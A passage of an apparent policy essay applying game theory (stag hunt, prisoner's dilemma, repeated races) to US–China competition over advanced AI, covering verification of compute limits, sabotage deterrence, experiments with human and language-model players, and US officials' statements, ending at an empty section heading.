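| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By the usual convention, the first number is the row player's payoff. That player gets 10 or 2 by cooperating and 0 or 1 by defecting, so cooperation is dominant and neither player needs to trust the other. If the first number is instead the column player's payoff, then R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which is a stag hunt. Their text describes a stag hunt, so they almost certainly meant the second reading.

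On that reading, the trust threshold is only 1/9. This fits their argument that even very imperfect verification could be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. But the numbers are only an illustration, and another of their examples is less encouraging. In that example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and is 90% sure that it could control it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because the risk of disaster is 10% if it builds and 20% if it doesn't. To prefer restraint, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would hold back.

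They use this example to show how a state could knowingly risk human survival, but it leaves out the other two dangers. If building also carried a 15% risk of an equally disastrous war, the total risk of building would be 23.5%, and restraint would be the safer choice. The safer choice therefore depends largely on how likely a preventive attack is, and nobody has direct experience from which to judge that.

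They also assume that governments put survival first, which makes them what Kydd calls security seekers. This matters because a government that wanted to dominate others for its own sake might accept dangers that a security seeker would avoid. The assumption is fair in a reply to people who say that America must race to protect itself, but it doesn't show that either government is a security seeker.

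### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. If a superintelligence escapes control, both states lose C. Each state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which makes it faster but carries a 15% chance of losing control if it wins.

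Let *y* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the winner takes everything, a state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses when

C ≥ (*y*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*b*)) − 1

and prefers to pause even against a rival that races when

C ≥ (0.85*y*/0.15)(e^*b* − 1) − 1.

The boost from racing, *b*, is 0.15 divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. In the paper's main case that measure is 0.1, so *b* is 1.5. The formulas then give these minimum values of C:

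| | Equal rivals | Leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0 |
| Follower pauses if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Leader pauses even if the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower pauses even if the rival races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Two equal rivals both race if C is below 1.6. Roussel and colleagues call this world "preemption", and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the rivals are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls "trust". Above 8.9, both pause, and the paper calls this "safe harmony".

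When one state has a clear lead, no value of C produces the world of trust. Both states race if C is below 1.4, and both pause if it is above 3.6. Between those values is "subversion", in which the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. The follower considers the risk worth taking because racing alone raises its chance of finishing first from 12% to 38%.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer two rivals are. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, describe preemption as dominant when rivals are nearly level, because the temptation to cut corners is greatest then. But by their formulas, a mutual pause between exact equals can hold once C reaches 1.6. When one side is well ahead, C must reach 3.6, because a follower with little chance of winning normally has less to lose by gambling. In this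 model at least, the Lawfare article seems right that close races are the easiest to stop.

The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. According to Roussel and colleagues, median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about that bad. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The choice of 15% matters in an unexpected way, because the same number sets how much speed a state gains by racing. For equal rivals, other values give:

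| Risk taken by racing | Mutual pause can hold if C is at least | Both pause whatever the other does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to keep. It also makes pausing alone harder, because a rival that takes bigger risks gets further ahead. If danger and speed were separate, a higher risk might not make pausing alone harder.

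Deadlock is impossible here too. After a mutual pause, one state still wins safely, and each has the same chance of winning as in an equal race, so neither loses anything by waiting. A government that doubted this, perhaps because it expected a pause to become permanent, might rank the outcomes differently.

Martin and Kelly (2026) also support restraint. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that outsiders could verify and independently audit limits on its development. Their case for restraint needs this verification unless restraint is best whatever the rival does. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only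 if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on goodwill.

### How decisive is the advantage?

In all these models, being first is valuable. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, accepts many of the assumptions behind racing but argues that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's, because it greatly increases the risks and even the first country to build AGI is less likely to gain a decisive advantage than it seems.

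In the LessWrong model, if a win has only a 50% chance of bringing a decisive advantage and is otherwise worth nothing, the value of a win (W) falls from 10 to 5. The crossover to the stag hunt then falls from 10% to about 5%.

However, doubts about AI's power are reasons to expect a smaller danger as well as a smaller prize. As Katzke and Futerman point out, a system that can overwhelm national armed forces is also the worst one to lose control of. An AI too weak to overwhelm them may also be too weak to cause the catastrophe. If |D| also fell by half, from 90 to 45, the crossover would return to 10%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore favours restraint most clearly if AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to win a war, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

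Governments act on their beliefs about the advantage, whether or not it exists. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that American AI may never be able to shift the balance of power dramatically, but that rivals who expect it to might still take extreme preventive action. They suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

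Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, conclude that the game is a stag hunt without relying on the risk of catastrophe. They observe that one person's use of an AI model does not prevent another's, although its owner can exclude people, as OpenAI excluded users in China. They therefore argue that both countries would gain more by cooperating on trade, safety and governance than by working alone. That may well be true, but it does not establish a stag hunt, because a country can prefer cooperation to working alone and still prefer above all to be the only one with the leading model. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma.

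### Who bears the harm

RAND's model and the LessWrong post both assume that a catastrophe hurts the two countries equally. A country whose rival is racing faces the catastrophe anyway, so it has much less reason to hold back alone, even if the shared danger gives both countries a reason to cooperate.

In the RAND example with *c* = 20, changing who pays, or when, changes the game.

| Who pays the cost of 20 | T | R | P | S | Game |
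|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, if either accelerates | 56 | 60 | 40 | 24 | Stag hunt |
| Both, only if an accelerating country is first | 62 | 60 | 40 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Only a country that accelerates | 56 | 60 | 40 | 44 | Harmony |

The second row fits a danger that comes from the winning AI itself. In that case, a country that accelerates alone has a 30% chance of losing to its careful rival and avoiding the harm, which is just enough to make accelerating worthwhile. The first row fits dangers that come from the race, such as a war. Both kinds of danger are possible, so it is hard to say which row is more accurate.

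The LessWrong post assumes that only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence would prevent or defeat any later one. If a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause a catastrophe, each additional racer would add to the danger. Suppose each racing country's AI has an independent chance, *q*, of causing one. With W = 10, L = −4 and D = −90, the game is never a stag hunt. It is deadlock when *q* is below 1.6%, a prisoner's dilemma up to 7.5%, chicken up to 10%, and harmony above that. Above 10%, a country would do better to stop even if its rival carried on, because joining the race would nearly double the danger.

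### When the two sides disagree about the risk

In both models, the two countries also share the same estimate of the risk. If their estimates differ, a government that thinks the risk is low can start a race that the other expects to be disastrous. Suppose A puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and B puts it at 20%, with the same values for winning, losing and catastrophe, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. A has deadlock preferences, because an equal race is worth 1.1 to it and a mutual pause is worth 0. B has stag hunt preferences, but it knows that A will race. It races too, because it expects −15.6 from racing and −21.2 from pausing alone.

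Evidence could change this. If A came to believe that the risk was 5%, it would want an enforceable treaty, and above 10% it would hold back as long as it trusted B to do the same. Research on the dangers of AI could therefore be a form of arms control. But B would benefit if A slowed down, so B has a reason to exaggerate the risk, and A has a reason to discount B's warnings. Experiments that A's own scientists can repeat should persuade A more than speeches would.

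The two sides might also agree about the risk without knowing that they agree. If both think the risk is 20%, but each believes the other thinks it is 2%, both will race. This is close to the perceptual dilemma that Plous described between the superpowers, except that each side misjudges the other's estimate of the danger rather than its motives.

### Slower development, sabotage and sharing

A choice between racing and stopping leaves out slower development, the option in RAND's model. To add it to the LessWrong example, suppose both countries could agree to proceed carefully, with an even chance of winning and only a 1% risk of catastrophe. The agreement would be worth 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 90, or about 2.1, to each country.

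A government that puts the risk of a full race at 2% expects a payoff of 1.1 from the race. It would refuse a complete halt, which is worth 0, but would prefer the careful pace to the race. It therefore has deadlock preferences about a ban and prisoner's dilemma preferences about a speed limit. With a speed limit, the stag hunt also begins at a lower risk, about 8% instead of 10%, because mutual restraint is worth more. A government's response to a proposed ban is a poor test of whether it would accept any limit. A speed limit might be much harder to verify, though, since inspectors would have to judge how carefully a country was working, not just whether it had stopped.

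Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The threat lowers T, the payoff from racing alone. In the LessWrong example with a 5% risk, T is 5. If sabotage stopped the project half the time and put the country back where it started, racing would still be worth 2.5. At that success rate, pausing would be the better choice only if successful sabotage left the country more than 5 below its starting point.

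*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage in a one-round game between the United States and China, and its result is less reassuring. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. The results differ partly because of what triggers an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues treat sabotage as a response to a bid for dominance, so a country can avoid it by holding back. If a country expects to be sabotaged either way, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

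A commentary from LawAI takes the opposite approach, proposing that the United States share its leading AI models with China. It argues that racing is too dangerous, that giving up advanced AI would be too great a loss, and that a model can be copied at almost no cost. In RAND's model, complete sharing would make B equal to A, so the gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), would fall to zero and any positive *c* would make mutual restraint stable. But the winner would have to hand over its AI model after winning the race, when keeping it would be most valuable. Unless the rival was confident beforehand that the winner would do so, it would have as much reason to race as before.

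## How does the AI race change when it is played over time?

Two rivals with prisoner's dilemma preferences can both hold back if each is able to punish the other later for cheating. Countries develop AI over years, so they may have time to do this. But if the first country to build superintelligence gains lasting dominance, a country that cheats and wins has no retaliation to fear.

A small lead might be enough to win. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, describes how a lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research, because better AI would speed up further improvements to AI. The leader could use its advantage to interfere with rivals' projects and eventually outmatch them militarily.

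### A race that any round might end

Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to a race played over repeated rounds. In each round, both countries choose the baseline or the accelerated pace. With probability δ, nobody reaches AGI and the race continues. Otherwise one country reaches it, both receive the payoffs of the one-round game, and the race ends. The probability δ plays the same role as the discount factor in an ordinary repeated game.

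While the race continues, each country also earns an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. This return is R′ if both keep to the baseline pace, T′ if the country accelerates alone and P′ if both accelerate. As before, *c* is the shared danger from acceleration. G is the gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − *x*)(A − B).

If each country must pick one pace and keep to it until the end, mutual restraint is stable when

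(1 − δ)(G − *c*) < δ(R′ − T′).

In a prisoner's dilemma G is larger than *c*, so this requires R′ to be larger than T′. A government would have to be better off in the meantime keeping to the careful pace than accelerating alone, and few are likely to expect that.

Restraint is easier if the countries can respond to each other. Under grim trigger, where both accelerate for good once either has done so, restraint holds when

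δ(R′ − P′)/(1 − δ) + *c* > (1 − δ)G + δ(T′ − P′).

With the earlier figures of A = 100, B = 20, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10, G is 16 and a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If the interim returns are all zero, the condition reduces to *c* > (1 − δ)G, so restraint holds as long as the chance of a breakthrough in each round is below 62.5%. Restraint is therefore possible even in a race that one breakthrough would end, because a country that accelerates has an advantage only until its rival responds. If no breakthrough comes before then, the two countries are level again and the race is more dangerous.

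The interim returns can undo this. If R′ = 2, T′ = 4 and P′ = 3, both countries earn more each round by racing, and restraint holds only if the chance of a breakthrough is between about 12% and 54%. Above that range, AGI seems so close that the prize is too tempting, and below it, the danger seems remote enough that the countries race for the ordinary profits.

Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if countries can detect acceleration. With interim returns of zero, a country that can accelerate unseen for *k* rounds is deterred if *c* ≥ (1 − δᵏ)G. If each round is a year, the figures above give these limits:

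| Chance of a breakthrough each year | Longest that acceleration can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 years |
| 10% | 9 years |
| 20% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2 years |
| 50% | 1 year |
| 65% | Restraint fails even with a response after one year |

Inspection that is fast enough when a breakthrough is distant could therefore be far too slow when one is near. If *c* were above 16, each round would be a stag hunt and there would be no such limit, but each country would still have to trust the other to hold back.

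The model also keeps the chance of a breakthrough constant, a limitation that Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. If the chance rises as knowledge accumulates, and both countries can foresee the year when it will pass 62.5%, both will accelerate in that year whatever has happened before. Neither can then be rewarded for holding back the year before, so both will accelerate in that year too, and so on back to the start, as in a repeated game with a known end date. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may therefore help to sustain restraint.

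### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported the idea, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

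Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, may grow with the distance above the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

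Both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) when they race together than when they pace together along the threshold. If the hazard is below this, racing is the only outcome. If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If it is higher still, pacing is the only outcome. Where the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally costly.

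Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, the firms discount the future at 30% a year, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The cutoffs are then hazards of 5% and 10% a year. The table compares the firms' behaviour in this model with their behaviour in a simpler game, in which each firm must choose at the start between pacing and racing forever. The payoffs are multiples of a firm's initial yearly profit.

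| Hazard per year | T | R | P | S | One choice for ever | Firms can see and respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 | Deadlock | Racing only |
| 7.5% | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | Stag hunt | Pacing only |

The ability to respond to each other's moves makes restraint possible in the prisoner's dilemma and removes the bad equilibrium of the stag hunt, much as moving in turn did in Wagner's argument. It doesn't prevent racing in the deadlock, because at a 3% hazard both firms earn more by racing than by pacing. Pacing might still be better for the rest of the world, but the model counts only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also took account of the harm to society.

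When the hazard is above the second cutoff, the race breaks down because the leader prefers to slow down, even while its rival catches up. The leader can make the world safer this way, but a firm that is level with a racing rival can't, since the rival pushes the frontier forward anyway. Once the firms are level, both keep pace with the threshold.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less growth by keeping to its pace. If safety advanced at 90% of the maximum speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1% and 2%. More patient firms also find pacing more attractive if the hazard grows during a race, since the worst of it comes later. But firms that start too far above the threshold may never slow down, because safety would take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing.

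All this assumes that both firms know where the threshold is. Real firms disagree about how safe their systems are, so each could claim to be keeping pace while the other thought it was racing.

### Capabilities that a rival cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its AI. In this version, risk and profit also begin at deployment. A firm that secretly races builds a lead throughout the lag, and that lead is permanent by the time its rival responds.

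In the example, the firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 0.9 years if the hazard is 6% a year, 2.7 years if it is 7.5%, and 6.1 years if it is 9%. They can sustain it with any lag if the hazard is 10% or more, but can't sustain it at all if the hazard is below 5%. Hidden progress therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough for both firms to want to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

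This version leaves out the danger that an AI causes a disaster while its developer is still testing it, because the risk starts only at deployment. Including that danger would make secret racing less attractive to a firm that took the danger seriously, but any secret racing that still happened would be worse for everyone else.

The players in this model are firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A government should care about more than the profits lost in a disaster, which favours pacing. It may also mind its rival's progress more than a firm would. That would mean a larger β, which lowers the first cutoff because racing together brings less benefit. But governments are better than firms at keeping secrets, and they have ways of hurting each other that firms do not.

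### Punishing a country before it wins

Root builds the possibility of attack into a series of games between the United States and China, beginning with the one-round game in which each sabotages the other. Later games add "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous AI.

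Repetition makes matters worse here, although it supports restraint in RAND's model. It helps when the injured side can restore the balance in a later round, but it hurts when success in one round gives a country a greater advantage in the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposed threat of sabotage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, with nuclear deterrence. Rivals could covertly degrade a state's training runs or, at the extreme, physically damage its data centres. The threat would solve the problem of having no later round in which to punish a defector, because rivals would punish it before the breakthrough.

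In RAND's model, the threat of sabotage can deter a country from cheating when the threat of a matching race can't. With a 50% chance of a breakthrough each round and two rounds of undetected acceleration, a cheating country expects a payoff of 62 if its rival then merely joins the race, compared with 60 from restraint. If it hasn't won by the time its rival discovers the cheating, its expected payoff is still 50. Sabotage would have to reduce this to less than 42 to make cheating unattractive. But the cheating country has a 75% chance of a breakthrough before its rival discovers anything, so deterrence by sabotage depends heavily on early warning.

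*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of sabotage isn't credible because neither country could hit the necessary targets without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, a government might reasonably gamble that its rival would hold back. The threat could also fail if it were believed, because a country that expected sabotage could hide or disperse its data centres, making it harder for its rival to tell whether it was racing.

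### How people play a race

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had people play a race over several rounds. Of the 471 people who signed up online, 340 completed it. They played in pairs, each as a company that chose between Safe development, which moved it one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Every race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

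Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Each round on its own is a deadlock, but the risk of a setback can change the game over the whole race. If each player makes the same choice in every round, their expected earnings produce the games below. The last column shows how often people actually chose Unsafe after the first round.

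| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race | Trust threshold | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | – | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

A maximum risk between about 13% and 51% would have made the whole race a prisoner's dilemma, but no group played with one.

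Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a 90% risk than at a 60% risk. They did not, although safe play required almost no trust at 90%. Allowing for players who copy each other's last move doesn't explain this. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's evolutionary model, at its main setting, predicts 98% unsafe play at a 60% risk and 2% at a 90% risk. A version with much more random behaviour fits the results better. The players' willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

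The other player's previous choice mattered more. The odds that someone would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had chosen it in the round before. This fits a stag hunt, in which each side tries to match the other, but it also fits simple retaliation.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while the other chose Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

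People playing for a few pounds may also ignore a risk that a government would study for months. In the game, only a winner could suffer a setback, so falling behind was a way to stay safe. A country that lost a real AI race would not be safe from a catastrophe that the winner caused.

### How language models play it

Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

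A model's average can be close to the human one even if the model plays differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, much closer to what game theory predicts than anything people did. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in one respect, since the other player's last move was the best predictor of its next one.

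The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the role. Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, so it is hard to say that a model has a general preference for racing or restraint.

A sensible move doesn't show that a model understood the game, either. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not give the seven main models the same test. These results are a reason to be careful with simulations that use language models in place of governments, since different wording could change which game the simulated governments appear to be playing.

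### What an agreement would have to make visible

In both RAND's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, restraint depends on seeing a rival speed up before that rival can win. The most visible sign of a rival speeding up would be a large number of specialised chips training a new AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build their proposal around such signs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades.

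The agreement would limit the computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. By the paper's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing AI, but developers could not train new models on that scale.

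To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track, because only a few companies can make them. Inspectors would then monitor the chips to check whether their owners were running existing AI or training new AI.

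Monitoring has to be fast as well as able to find a cluster of chips. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days, and a yearly inspection might find only idle machines. One such run would not produce superintelligence, but a country could do many between inspections, so monitoring would probably have to be continuous.

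Research would be harder to monitor than chips. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable AI with the same amount of computation. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after three years a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as one 27 times larger does now. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. A few researchers with a new idea are much easier to hide than a data centre, so the research ban seems the weakest part of the scheme.

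The checks would also expose secrets unrelated to cheating, the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. Scher and colleagues count the sensitive information that verification could leak among the drawbacks, along with the loss of useful AI and of the American lead, but they argue that racing would be worse.

With a halt, however, inspectors would not have to make the difficult judgement of how capable each country's AI was and how far safety research had come, as they would to verify pacing. They would mainly have to establish whether anyone was carrying out banned training or research.

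The agreement would also have to cover more than two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, another country's developers would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect most countries to join in return for security and access to permitted AI, or under the threat of sanctions. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project that broke the rules. Unlike under the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, states would have agreed beforehand on what would justify an attack.

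Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that governments lacked the political will. They also warned that advances in AI could make the scheme less effective. The longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to find, and the more a developer can do with the chips they miss.

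## Is US–China competition in advanced AI a deadlock?

A scheme for halting or slowing advanced AI is useful only if the United States and China both want some kind of limit. People who call their competition a deadlock claim that at least one of the two governments would rather have both countries race (P) than have both keep to any limit (R). One such government is enough for a deadlock, because no limit can then leave both better off.

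The claim that US–China competition in advanced AI is a deadlock can be tested only if it specifies which limit both governments would reject. A government may prefer a race to a complete halt but still want a slower pace, and the country that is ahead may reject equal limits but accept terms that preserve its lead. It would be very hard to show that either government would refuse every possible limit. The public evidence is mainly about whether they would limit how fast their companies develop the most capable AI.

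### Why a government might refuse a limit

A government might prefer the race because it thinks the danger is small, is confident of winning, or expects great benefits from having more capable AI sooner. It might also refuse a limit because it doesn't believe anyone could check whether its rival was complying.

Low perceived danger, confidence and high expected benefits can each produce a real deadlock. Suppose a government compares a race with a limit by adding the benefits of faster progress to the ground it expects to gain on its rival, then subtracting the extra danger. With invented figures:

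| Government's view | Benefits of speed | Ground gained | Extra danger | Race compared with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 4 | 3 | 10 | −3: prefers the limit |
| Thinks the danger is smaller | 4 | 3 | 5 | +2: prefers the race |
| Is more confident of winning | 4 | 7 | 10 | +1: prefers the race |
| Expects greater benefits | 8 | 3 | 10 | +1: prefers the race |

Confidence is probably the least stable of these reasons. One country gains ground only if the other loses it, so the two governments can't both be right to expect a gain of 7, and they may eventually learn which is wrong as the race continues. A serious accident could quickly change a government's view of the danger. High expected benefits are harder to dispute because a limit would delay some of them, although negotiators could exempt uses such as medicine.

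Doubt about whether a treaty can be verified is an assurance problem, even though it can look like deadlock. A stag hunt player with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = −10 must be about 92% sure that its rival will comply before it complies itself. It would refuse a treaty if it put that chance at 60%, but would sign if inspectors could raise the chance to 95%. A deadlock player with P = 3 and R = 2 would refuse even if it were certain that its rival would comply.

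An official who objects that China would cheat, or that America would, has not said whether a limit would be welcome if cheating were impossible. A government that doesn't want a limit can also use the objection as an excuse. One way to tell whether the concern is sincere is to see whether the government tries to address cheating, for example by paying for research on inspection or proposing a trial of it.

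### What American officials have said and done

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. It described a race for global dominance in AI and proposed lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and stricter enforcement of export controls on chips. It also recommended testing the most capable models for national security risks and researching how to make AI easier to control.

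The administration clearly did not want to hold back while China raced (P > S), but players have that preference in the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. The plan does not compare racing to a limit on both countries. Nicholson's 1903 memorandum on the Seistan railway had the same gap.

President Trump came closer to making the comparison in September 2026. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reports that he rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity and that his priority was to keep the United States ahead of China. Two days later, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). These remarks fit a deadlock player who sees little danger and badly wants to win.

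*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that at his White House summit with Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is probably the best evidence for deadlock, but it is ambiguous. He was ranking the race above a limit if he meant guardrails on both countries, but only refusing to hold back alone if he meant guardrails on American companies. A limit that froze both countries' positions would have preserved the American lead, so his stated reason makes more sense on the second reading, unless he expected the lead to grow or China to cheat.

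Trump sounded different in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where he opposed global regulation of AI but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, LessWrong, 2026). He had already told NBC that the two leaders had not discussed what even minimum guardrails would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have been polite to his host. He may also have no settled preference between a race and a limit, since nobody seems to have offered him a specific limit to consider.

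US export controls are weaker evidence of a deadlock than they seem. Three days before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts expected the curbs to test the countries' détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). But a government with any of the preference rankings considered here would want its rival to hold back, so the controls do not show whether the United States would slow down if China did.

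The controls may change the game, though. If they widen the American lead, the United States can expect more from a race and has less reason to want a limit, while China has more reason to want one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China succeeds, a later agreement will be harder to verify, because inspectors will no longer be able to track its new chips through a few foreign suppliers.

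### Americans who want to slow down

Many Americans close to the technology want limits on it. Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026) reports that staff at AI companies and some members of Congress called for limits in the same week that Trump dismissed the risk of extinction. Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development included an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and coordinated international guardrails. Trump called such concerns a hoax and said that a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail needed, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

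Amodei's other critics have better arguments. Some worry about protecting the leading companies, and some object that China would catch up if American companies alone slowed down. Amodei's international guardrails would meet the second objection only if China accepted them and others could verify that it had.

Amodei has also argued for strict controls on selling chips to China. This is consistent with wanting a slowdown, because a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer before its rival catches up. But the Chinese government may see the two proposals together as a plan to make an American advantage permanent.

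None of these people decides American policy. But a later administration could rank the outcomes differently from this one, just as Japan's preferences about naval limits changed when different officers took charge.

### What Chinese officials have said and done

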